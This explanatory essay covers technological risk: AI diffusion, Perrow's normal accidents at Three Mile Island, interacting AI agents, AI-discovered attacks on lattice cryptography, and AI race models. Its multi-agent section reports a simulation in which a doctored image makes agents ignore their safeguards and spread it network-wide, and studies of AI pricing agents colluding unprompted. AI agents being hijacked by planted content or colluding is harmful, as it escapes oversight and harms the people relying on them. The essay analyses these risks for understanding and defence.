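The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. In a presentation of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

Invention is distinct from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, in which people adopt the product. A review on Jotwell, a site where scholars discuss legal writing, illustrates this with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, using it in a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading firms to rely on the tool is diffusion. Most recent progress in generative AI has been invention.

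Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned buildings, machines and jobs around electricity, which took about 40 years. Hospitals, banks and airlines would have to make similar changes for AI, and they have good reason to be careful, because mistakes can kill people or ruin a business. Andrews describes research on everyday habits that supports this. A driver who buys an electric car, for example, also has to learn new routines for charging and longer trips.

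Some evidence suggests that AI follows this pattern. The essay cites a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. AI's small effects on GDP and employment so far are consistent with this.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, regulators have more time than the test scores suggest. They can watch how people use AI in each industry, fix problems as they appear and learn from small failures, much as Wildavsky recommended. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience and encourage adoption, because hospitals and small companies need modern defences too.

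Faster progress in the laboratory doesn't refute this argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view. METR's finding about Anthropic measures invention, so by the same logic it shouldn't change anyone's mind by itself.

But adoption may be speeding up as well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Electricity companies never grew that fast. Revenue is a rough guide to adoption, since a few heavy users can account for much of it, but an eightfold rise in spending usually means that use has grown too. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal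 Technology*, also objects that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

A bigger weakness is that some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. Law firms may take 20 years to reorganise themselves around AI, but a criminal who wants to break into their computers can start using it sooner because he doesn't have to satisfy a compliance department or clients. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own products, so slow diffusion elsewhere does little to slow AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for jobs and economic growth but much weaker for misuse by small groups, where slow adoption may even increase the danger by leaving defenders with old tools.

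### The cost of delay

Slowing a beneficial technology can lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so each year's delay to a technology that would halve that number would lead to about 300,000 more deaths. The delay might still be worthwhile if it made a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, a one-year delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 4,000.

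Waiting lowers a step risk only if people use the time to test the technology, write rules or build defences. If they don't, a pause has all the drawbacks of delay and almost none of the benefits.

Governments can speed up some technologies and slow down others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. AI could help protect people by finding flaws in software, designing drugs and spotting outbreaks earlier, so the acceleration that worries people could also speed up part of the response.

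How much AI can speed up a response depends on which part of the response is slowest. In January 2020, scientists designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, after eleven months spent mostly on trials and manufacturing. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days, while having factories ready and volunteers already signed up for trials could have saved months.

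## Interaction effects

A technology's effects can depend on what else is present. Scientists may design a vaccine in two days, but it can't save anyone until a factory can make it. Similarly, a technology that is fairly safe by itself may be much less safe alongside something else.

People use the word "interaction" for three different things. Parts of one system can interact, as when a driver doesn't notice leaking brakes because the warning light has also failed. Separate technologies can interact, as when mobile phones made driving more dangerous without any change to the cars. Risk factors can also interact; for example, drinking may add more danger to fast driving than to slow driving.

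The evidence is best for interactions between parts of a system, because investigators can take a broken machine apart and work out what happened. It is weaker for historical effects, such as how missiles changed the Cold War, because nobody can rerun the period without them.

### Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of interacting parts after an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In his theory, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if there is little slack between its parts, so a change in one quickly affects the others. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, since it falls quickly and anyone can see what will happen. A large university is complex but loosely coupled, since its departments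 affect one another in odd ways but usually slowly enough for someone to sort out the problem.

The reactor at Three Mile Island had both properties. It used two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat away from the radioactive core, and the secondary loop took that heat and turned it into steam to drive a turbine. *Book Review*, a university course's guide to Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), describes four failures that combined:

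1. Two pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. The turbine shut down, and the secondary loop stopped removing heat.
2. Emergency pumps started automatically, but maintenance workers had closed the valves in front of them two days earlier, so no water got through. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this.
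3. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as it was supposed to. The valve then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed. In fact, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

All of this happened within 13 seconds. The reactor shut down its chain reaction automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat for days afterwards. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves on the emergency pumps. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about 32,000 gallons of cooling water.

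The operators then made things worse by following their procedures. Other emergency pumps were forcing cold water into the core, and the instruments suggested that a tank called the pressuriser was almost full. This tank normally contains a cushion of steam that absorbs shocks, and without the steam a shock could burst the pipes, so the operators cut back the cold water. That would have been sensible if the relief valve had been closed. Because the valve was open, the core lost too much water and about half of the core melted. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded and produced about half the pressure the containment building was designed to withstand. The building held, and little radiation escaped.

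None of the four failures was serious by itself. The plant had a backup for the first one, but backups are less reliable than they seem if one mistake can disable all of them. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 times. But suppose a maintenance worker also leaves the valves closed on both pumps once in 1,000 times. The chance of losing both then rises to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared mistake. Adding a third pump would hardly help if the same mistake disabled it too.

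### Whether accidents are inevitable

Perrow argued that any system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called them "normal accidents" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He concluded that people shouldn't build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Perrow thought that extra safety equipment doesn't solve the problem because it adds more parts that can interact. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature came loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, which partly melted the core. Perrow also thought that these systems need to be managed in two contradictory ways. Operators need the freedom to improvise because they will face surprises, but tight coupling requires central control because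 one operator's decision immediately affects everyone else.

A group of researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which they called high-reliability organisations. They attributed the low number of accidents to leaders who put safety first, staff who learn from near misses, a strong culture of reliability and plenty of backups. If they are right, good management can make up for a dangerous design.

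Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, disagree with both sides. They accept Perrow's argument about backups but point out that backups are the only remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a safer one, remove unnecessary parts, or put more slack between the remaining parts. Simple changes can help too, such as plugs that fit only the correct socket. Engineers don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since some safeguards, such as a ship's lifeboats, work whatever the cause.

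Dulac and colleagues reply to the other researchers that most of the safe systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors, limit how planes pass between them, and keep planes far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before a collision. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay planes or send them elsewhere. The other researchers also wrote that staff in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, so the systems can't be very interactively complex. Dulac and colleagues contrast these systems with the space shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, at least if any backup also failed. NASA had issued over 3,000 waivers allowing the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems.

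This reply could make Perrow's theory impossible to test, because his supporters could call any safe system "loosely coupled". Dulac and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by pointing to features anyone could observe before an accident, such as the distance between planes. But there is no agreed way to measure either property, so people could still disagree about how to classify a new technology.

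The inevitability of accidents also matters less than it seems, because inevitable accidents can still be rare. A plant with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year will eventually have one if it runs forever, but it has about a 99% chance of running for a century without one. When Perrow wrote about Three Mile Island, nobody could estimate the accident rate well, because the industry had only about 500 reactor-years of experience (the operating years of all reactors added together), and fewer than 35 of those came from reactors as large as the one that failed. The world now has roughly 20,000 reactor-years, during which two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, have released large amounts of radiation. Perrow was right to expect more accidents, but whether they are frequent and harmful enough to justify giving up nuclear power depends partly on how many people die from the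 alternatives.

Interactive complexity and tight coupling look like real risk factors that engineers can often reduce but can't always remove. For example, no design can stop nuclear fuel from producing heat after a shutdown, so every large reactor needs some form of cooling that keeps working afterward.

### Interacting AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that can carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing software or buying supplies. When agents from different companies exchange messages and money, they form a larger system that nobody designed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict occurs between agents with different goals. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want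 them to compete.

Their best example of real damage involves much simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated traders reacted to falling prices and to one another, and trading volume rose to almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later researchers concluded that these programs contributed to the crash but didn't start it. An automatic five-second pause in an important futures market helped to stop the fall by adding slack, as Dulac and colleagues would recommend. Prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon.

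More capable agents can pass on errors in words as well as prices. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly at first, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per rewrite. Current models are far more accurate, so these figures are out of date, but small losses will still add up if the chain is long and nobody checks the text against the original.

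Harmful instructions can spread in the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulated network of up to a million agents in which a single doctored image made one agent ignore its safeguards and pass the image on. The number of rounds needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubles every round, for example, a million agents are compromised within 20 rounds.

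Whether an outbreak like this takes off depends on how many others each compromised agent infects. If the average is 0.9, one infection leads to about ten in total before the outbreak dies out. If it is 1.1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to infect. A small increase in how often agents communicate could therefore turn a minor outbreak into a serious one, and tests of a single agent wouldn't reveal that risk.

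More recent work has found similar problems with newer systems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites studies in which AI traders copied one another even more than human traders do, and in which AI agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 1,600 records of AI agents working in teams, which found 14 ways they failed. Many of these failures came from ambiguous instructions or poor division of the work. Adding more agents often did little to improve reliability.

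One remedy is to have some agents check the work of others. Perrow's objection to backups applies, because a checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may share its blind spots. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of models to power most agents, which would make shared mistakes more likely. A checker from a different developer should be closer to an independent backup.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A company can shut down a faulty team of its own agents, but not agents that belong to someone else.

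*Institutional AI* (2026) warns that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". The evidence supports testing agents together, not only one at a time. It doesn't show how much harm to expect, since most of it comes from experiments and simulations, and the 2010 flash crash was over within an hour. Agents that controlled power stations or weapons might leave less time to recover.

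### Combinations of technologies

The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. If there are *n* technologies, the number of pairs is:

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

| Technologies | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |

Suppose a government has enough experts to review 20 pairs of technologies a year. Reviewing every pair among 10 technologies would take them just over two years, and reviewing every pair among 20 would take nine and a half. If one more technology appeared every year after that, each would add at least 20 new pairs, so the experts would never catch up.

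These figures exaggerate the work, because most pairs, such as contact lenses and combine harvesters, hardly affect each other. Experts could discard most of the list in an afternoon and study the rest. But a quick review will tend to keep only the combinations that already sound dangerous. Governments also tend to divide the work by technology. An agency that approves drugs and another that regulates software might each do its job well, while neither examines software that designs drugs.

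But some of the most dangerous combinations are obvious, and people develop them on purpose.

### Warheads and missiles

Early long-range missiles were poor weapons. The V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945, carried about a tonne of explosive and often missed its target by several kilometres. Early nuclear bombs were too heavy for these missiles. The one that destroyed Nagasaki weighed more than four and a half tonnes, so an aircraft had to carry it, and aircraft take hours to cross an ocean and can be shot down.

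Hydrogen bombs made accuracy much less important. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so a bomb with a million times the energy of a V-2's warhead destroys buildings about 100 times as far away. If a one-tonne warhead wrecks everything within 50 metres, a one-megaton warhead wrecks everything within about 5 kilometres. A missile that misses by 3 kilometres would still destroy its target with the one-megaton warhead, but would be almost useless with the one-tonne warhead.

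In 1954, American scientists expected to make hydrogen bombs light enough for a missile, so a committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann recommended relaxing the accuracy required of the planned Atlas missile from about 500 metres to several kilometres. That made the missile much easier to build. By the early 1960s, both superpowers could destroy a city on another continent in about half an hour, with no effective defence.

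Combining hydrogen bombs with ballistic missiles also gave leaders less opportunity to catch and correct mistakes. Leaders could recall bombers but not missiles, and those who detected incoming bombers had hours to find out whether the attack was real. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the live screens of the American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack, but they had only minutes to do it. Neither hydrogen bombs nor missiles alone would have created such a short deadline.

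A better review of technological combinations probably wouldn't have prevented the pairing of missiles with hydrogen bombs. The American and Soviet governments wanted the combination because they understood what it could do.

### AI and cryptography

The combination of AI and cryptography is more recent, and so far it has caused much less danger than the headlines suggested.

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied together to produce a given number. A powerful enough quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster, could solve this problem. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker could copy encrypted data now and decode it later. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out that this is especially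 serious for face scans, because people can change a stolen password but not their face.

In August 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, published cryptographic standards meant to resist quantum computers. Two of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. A typical lattice problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks do not use this pattern and treat structured lattices as if they were as hard to break as ordinary ones.

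On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a quantum algorithm that uses the pattern and is much faster than any earlier method for very large lattices of certain kinds.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, concludes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the current standards. Some of the panel had received the results two weeks before publication. They estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks are also impractical, but they need vastly less computation than the new one.

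A new method can be faster than an old one on very large problems but slower on the ones people use. Suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ *n*)²). These formulas are invented, but the second grows in the same general way as Anthropic's algorithm.

| Size of problem (*n*) | Steps with old method | Steps with new method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴⁰ |
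| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ |

The new method performs very poorly at the smallest size and far better at the largest. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the size that matters for Anthropic's speed-up stays at 256, because the stronger versions of these standards use more blocks of that size instead of larger blocks.

Some of those who offered reassurance had a stake in the standards. NIST published them, and one member of the review group works for IBM, which helped develop the underlying algorithms. But Ryan, who works for a separate security company, reached the same conclusion. So did Britain's cybersecurity agency and Anthropic, which would have had a more impressive result if its attack had been practical.

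The long-term risk is less certain. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect the attack to improve in the near future, but nobody knows whether the improvements will threaten the standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from a cryptocurrency executive's verdict, which fairly describes the practical danger today. But the same article reports that Anthropic's findings lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. AI results can also build on one another. According to CIRG, researchers have already used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to find slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

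On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its new standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Someone has just found a new attack on these standards, but the main alternative is to keep using RSA and similar systems, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. Biometric Update reports that NIST will also retire those older systems sooner, although it hasn't given new dates. Ryan advised people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now, because they would be more likely to lose data by making a mistake in a hurried change. This is compatible with NIST's advice, which is for organisations that haven't yet switched.

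This case involves AI, cryptography and quantum computing. AI found the algorithm, but only a huge quantum computer could run it. The same research found no better way for ordinary computers to attack the main lattice-based cryptosystems. A review of AI and cryptography that ignored quantum computing would have missed the result.

A technology can couple systems that look separate. Ryan notes that Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and most web servers already support ML-KEM. A practical attack on ML-KEM could therefore affect all of them at once, just as the closed valves at Three Mile Island disabled both emergency pumps.

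To reduce this danger, CIRG recommends combining two encryption schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends what NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility, the ability to replace an encryption method without interrupting the systems that use it. Crypto agility, a form of loose coupling, can be slow to achieve because many applications and devices come with their own encryption and someone has to update each one, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports. It also can't protect data that an attacker has already copied.

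### Adding and multiplying risk factors

Risk factors such as speed and wide access can interact too, but whether they "reinforce" each other depends on the arithmetic.

Suppose 1% of technologies with neither risk factor A nor risk factor B cause a disaster. Factor A alone raises this to 2%, factor B alone to 3%, and both together to 5%.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 1% | 3% |
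| **With A** | 2% | 5% |

Suppose a risk is 1% with neither factor A nor factor B, 2% with A alone, 3% with B alone, and 5% with both. If the effects added up, A would contribute one percentage point and B would contribute two, so the risk with both would be 4%. If they multiplied, A would double the risk and B would triple it, giving 6%. Because the actual figure is 5%, the factors reinforce each other on the additive scale but partly offset each other on the multiplicative scale. Both descriptions are correct, so any claim that two factors reinforce each other should specify the scale.

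The choice of scale affects decisions. Suppose a government can remove factor A from either 1,000 technologies that also have factor B or 1,000 that don't. In the first group, this would cut the number of disasters from 50 to 30, preventing 20. In the second, it would cut the number from 20 to 10, preventing 10. The government should start with the first group, but someone who compared only percentages might choose the second, because its reduction is 50% rather than 40%. The additive scale is usually better for deciding where to act because it measures the number of disasters prevented.

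Two risk factors together can be much more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects. In a 1979 study of American workers who installed asbestos insulation, asbestos alone made death from lung cancer about five times as likely, and smoking alone made it about 11 times as likely. For asbestos workers who smoked, it was about 53 times as likely. That is close to the result of multiplying the two risks (55) and far more than if the extra risks had added up (15). Some later studies found a weaker combined effect.

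Researchers could measure this because they had records of many thousands of workers, but no one has records of thousands of dangerous technologies. Even with 1,000 technologies with both risk factors A and B, 50 of which caused disasters, the 95% range for the true risk would run from below 4% to above 6%. The data would fit a formula that adds the two risks, one that multiplies them, or anything in between. So people have to choose a formula for technologies by thinking about how the harm happens.

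Multiplying probabilities makes sense when several things all have to happen for harm to occur. If one group in ten tries to build a weapon, and one attempt in 20 succeeds, the chance that a given group builds one is one in 200. If either number is zero, so is the risk. When there are separate routes to harm, it makes sense to add their probabilities instead. A laboratory with a 1% chance of an accidental leak and a 2% chance of a theft has about a 3% chance of losing a pathogen, and perfect locks would not prevent the leaks. For many technologies, estimating the risk takes both operations, because there are several routes to harm and each has several steps.

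### What this means for scoring schemes

A scheme that scores technologies on several characteristics needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose experts rate two technologies from 1 to 5 for destructive power and ease of access.

| Technology | Power | Access | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but devastating | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Common but milder | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Adding the scores ranks the first technology as more dangerous, and multiplying ranks the second. The experts haven't changed their minds about anything.

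The product also depends on where the scale starts. If the experts used 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the first technology would score 4 × 0 = 0, as though it posed no risk. The scores also show only order, so a power score of 5 might mean a million times as much harm as a score of 1, rather than five times as much. In that case, neither the sum nor the product would be close to the real risk.

Better schemes would use quantities where possible, such as the number of people able to use a technology and the deaths that one use could cause. Multiplying these by a probability of misuse gives expected deaths. Where only rough ratings exist, publishing the separate scores and checking whether the ranking stays the same under a different formula is safer. If the ranking changes, the scheme provides no basis for preferring one version. A government can learn more from Jonathan Tucker's ratings of high,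 medium and low, for example, than from a single total, and the IRGC's decision not to rank its twelve contributing factors looks sensible.

### Interactions that lower risk

Some combinations of technologies make the world safer. Rockets made hydrogen bombs much more dangerous, but they also put cameras into orbit. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States launched its first successful spy satellites in 1960 on rockets adapted from the Thor missile, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Satellites later allowed each side to check that the other was keeping to arms control treaties without having to trust it or send inspectors, but they also helped both sides choose targets.

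A technology can increase safety by defending against another, so the offence-defence balance can improve even while weapons improve. A reviewer who looked only for dangerous pairs of technologies would miss this and might recommend slowing down the defence. Counting pairs also ignores the order in which technologies arrive, which matters. A vaccine can prevent a pandemic if it exists before the pathogen escapes, but can only shorten the pandemic if it arrives two years later.

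AI has already improved cryptography in some ways. Anthropic's November results weakened confidence in structured lattices and strengthened it in unstructured ones, which are less efficient but give attackers less to exploit. CIRG regards the findings as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices can resist quantum computers. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), thinks people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack encryption, because surviving such attacks is the only reason to trust it.

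Whether finding an attack helps depends largely on timing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its researchers used a model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. No production system was affected, so cryptographers could reconsider the design with little disruption. If HAWK had already been protecting software updates on a billion phones, the same discovery would have been an emergency.

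## Incentives and institutions

Anthropic gained from finding and publishing a flaw in HAWK, so its interests matched those of anyone who might have relied on the system. With other technologies, people gain from causing harm. Even a few ordinary users with good reasons for what they do may be enough to make such a technology dangerous.

### Harm with ordinary motives

Bostrom calls this a Type-2 vulnerability, in which the danger comes from common motives such as money, convenience and fear. In the Type-1 cases behind his vulnerable world hypothesis, it comes from the few people willing to destroy civilisation (the "apocalyptic residual").

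A Type-2a vulnerability exists when some level of technology gives powerful actors both the ability to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use it. Bostrom's main example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each be fairly sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were almost impossible to find. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a wide area. The side that struck first would then destroy the other and survive fairly well itself.

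Suppose a country would lose 10 million people if it struck first and 100 million if its enemy did. A government that wanted only to minimize deaths among its own citizens would strike first if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 10%. If the enemy had submarines that could retaliate, so that the country would lose 90 million people even if it struck first, the threshold would be 90%. The enemy can do the same calculation, so the more one side fears an attack, the more reason the other has to fear one.

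Some ways of guaranteeing retaliation worked better than others. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but a country with enough of them could also threaten to destroy the other side's missiles first.

The harm in a Type-2a case can also be uncertain. Bostrom classifies his story about a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere as Type-2a because fear of a German bomb might have persuaded the scientists to go ahead.

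A Type-2b vulnerability exists if a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. Bostrom calls his example "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might be heading for 15°C or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. The problem would also be worse if fossil fuels were cheaper and more abundant, or if the warming stayed hidden for decades and then arrived suddenly. No single driver or power station could cause the disaster, or prevent it by stopping.

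Suppose each of a million factory owners can save $10,000 a year with a process that does $50,000 of damage, spread evenly over the world's population. Each owner's share of the damage from their own factory is far less than a cent. If they all use the process, the owners save $10 billion and the world loses $50 billion.

CFCs posed a problem of this kind, but governments had only a few producers to regulate. Fossil fuels are harder to regulate because billions of people burn them.

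### A model of a race

Competition can create a Type-2a vulnerability even if every competitor wants to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

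Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. That would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, overtaking would pay. The leader therefore settles on:

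*s* = lead / *e* = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The result is a 40% chance of a disaster that neither team wants. If enmity were 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%.

When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI riskier. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

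| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here, and so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any hope of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Extra teams tend to make the race closer. In this example, the average gap between the best two teams falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

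There are exceptions. Extra teams can lower the danger slightly if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. When capability and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

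### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. In many industries, precautions also help sell the product. An airline wouldn't buy a plane that reached the market a year early but often crashed. If customers can see that an AI system is unreliable, the safest developer might win, but they can't punish a developer for a hidden flaw until it causes harm.

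The model also has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along several other lines of progress, because of both industry constraints and government priorities. A company that wants to put AI into factories may not care much who builds the most capable AI system. However, if several developers could each cause a disaster, the model would understate the danger.

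The model caps enmity at 1, which rules out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but real governments may have that preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

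Finally, the teams in the model have no laws or treaties and can't make binding promises. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same model and considers one such promise. Developers would agree in advance to give away much of any enormous profit, so winning would matter less.

The finding about knowledge applies only to knowledge of capability. Knowledge of each side's precautions might well make a race safer, and a treaty would need inspectors who could check those precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counts secrecy as one of the harms of racing, because it prevents a proper public debate.

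### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as such models predict, analysing the choices of 338 participants who played a game in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

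The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the other player had just made one. People also tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

The researchers hadn't planned the analyses behind these last findings. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). In the experiment, a setback affected only the player who took the risks, while an AI disaster could affect everyone. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people copy a rival's risks, but weaker evidence about the effect of falling behind. Copying can also reduce risk, because players were more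 likely to switch to safe development after their rival had played safely.

### The United States and China

AI developers probably know a lot about one another's capabilities, because outsiders test every important model soon after its release. The race is also close, even between open-weight and closed models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this combination would be dangerous. Even so, the leading companies haven't abandoned precautions. For example, Anthropic blocks dangerous biological requests, even though this must annoy some legitimate customers.

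The model's rule for the leading team closely resembles an argument Dario Amodei has made about countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over China allows, because slowing any further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against slowing down.

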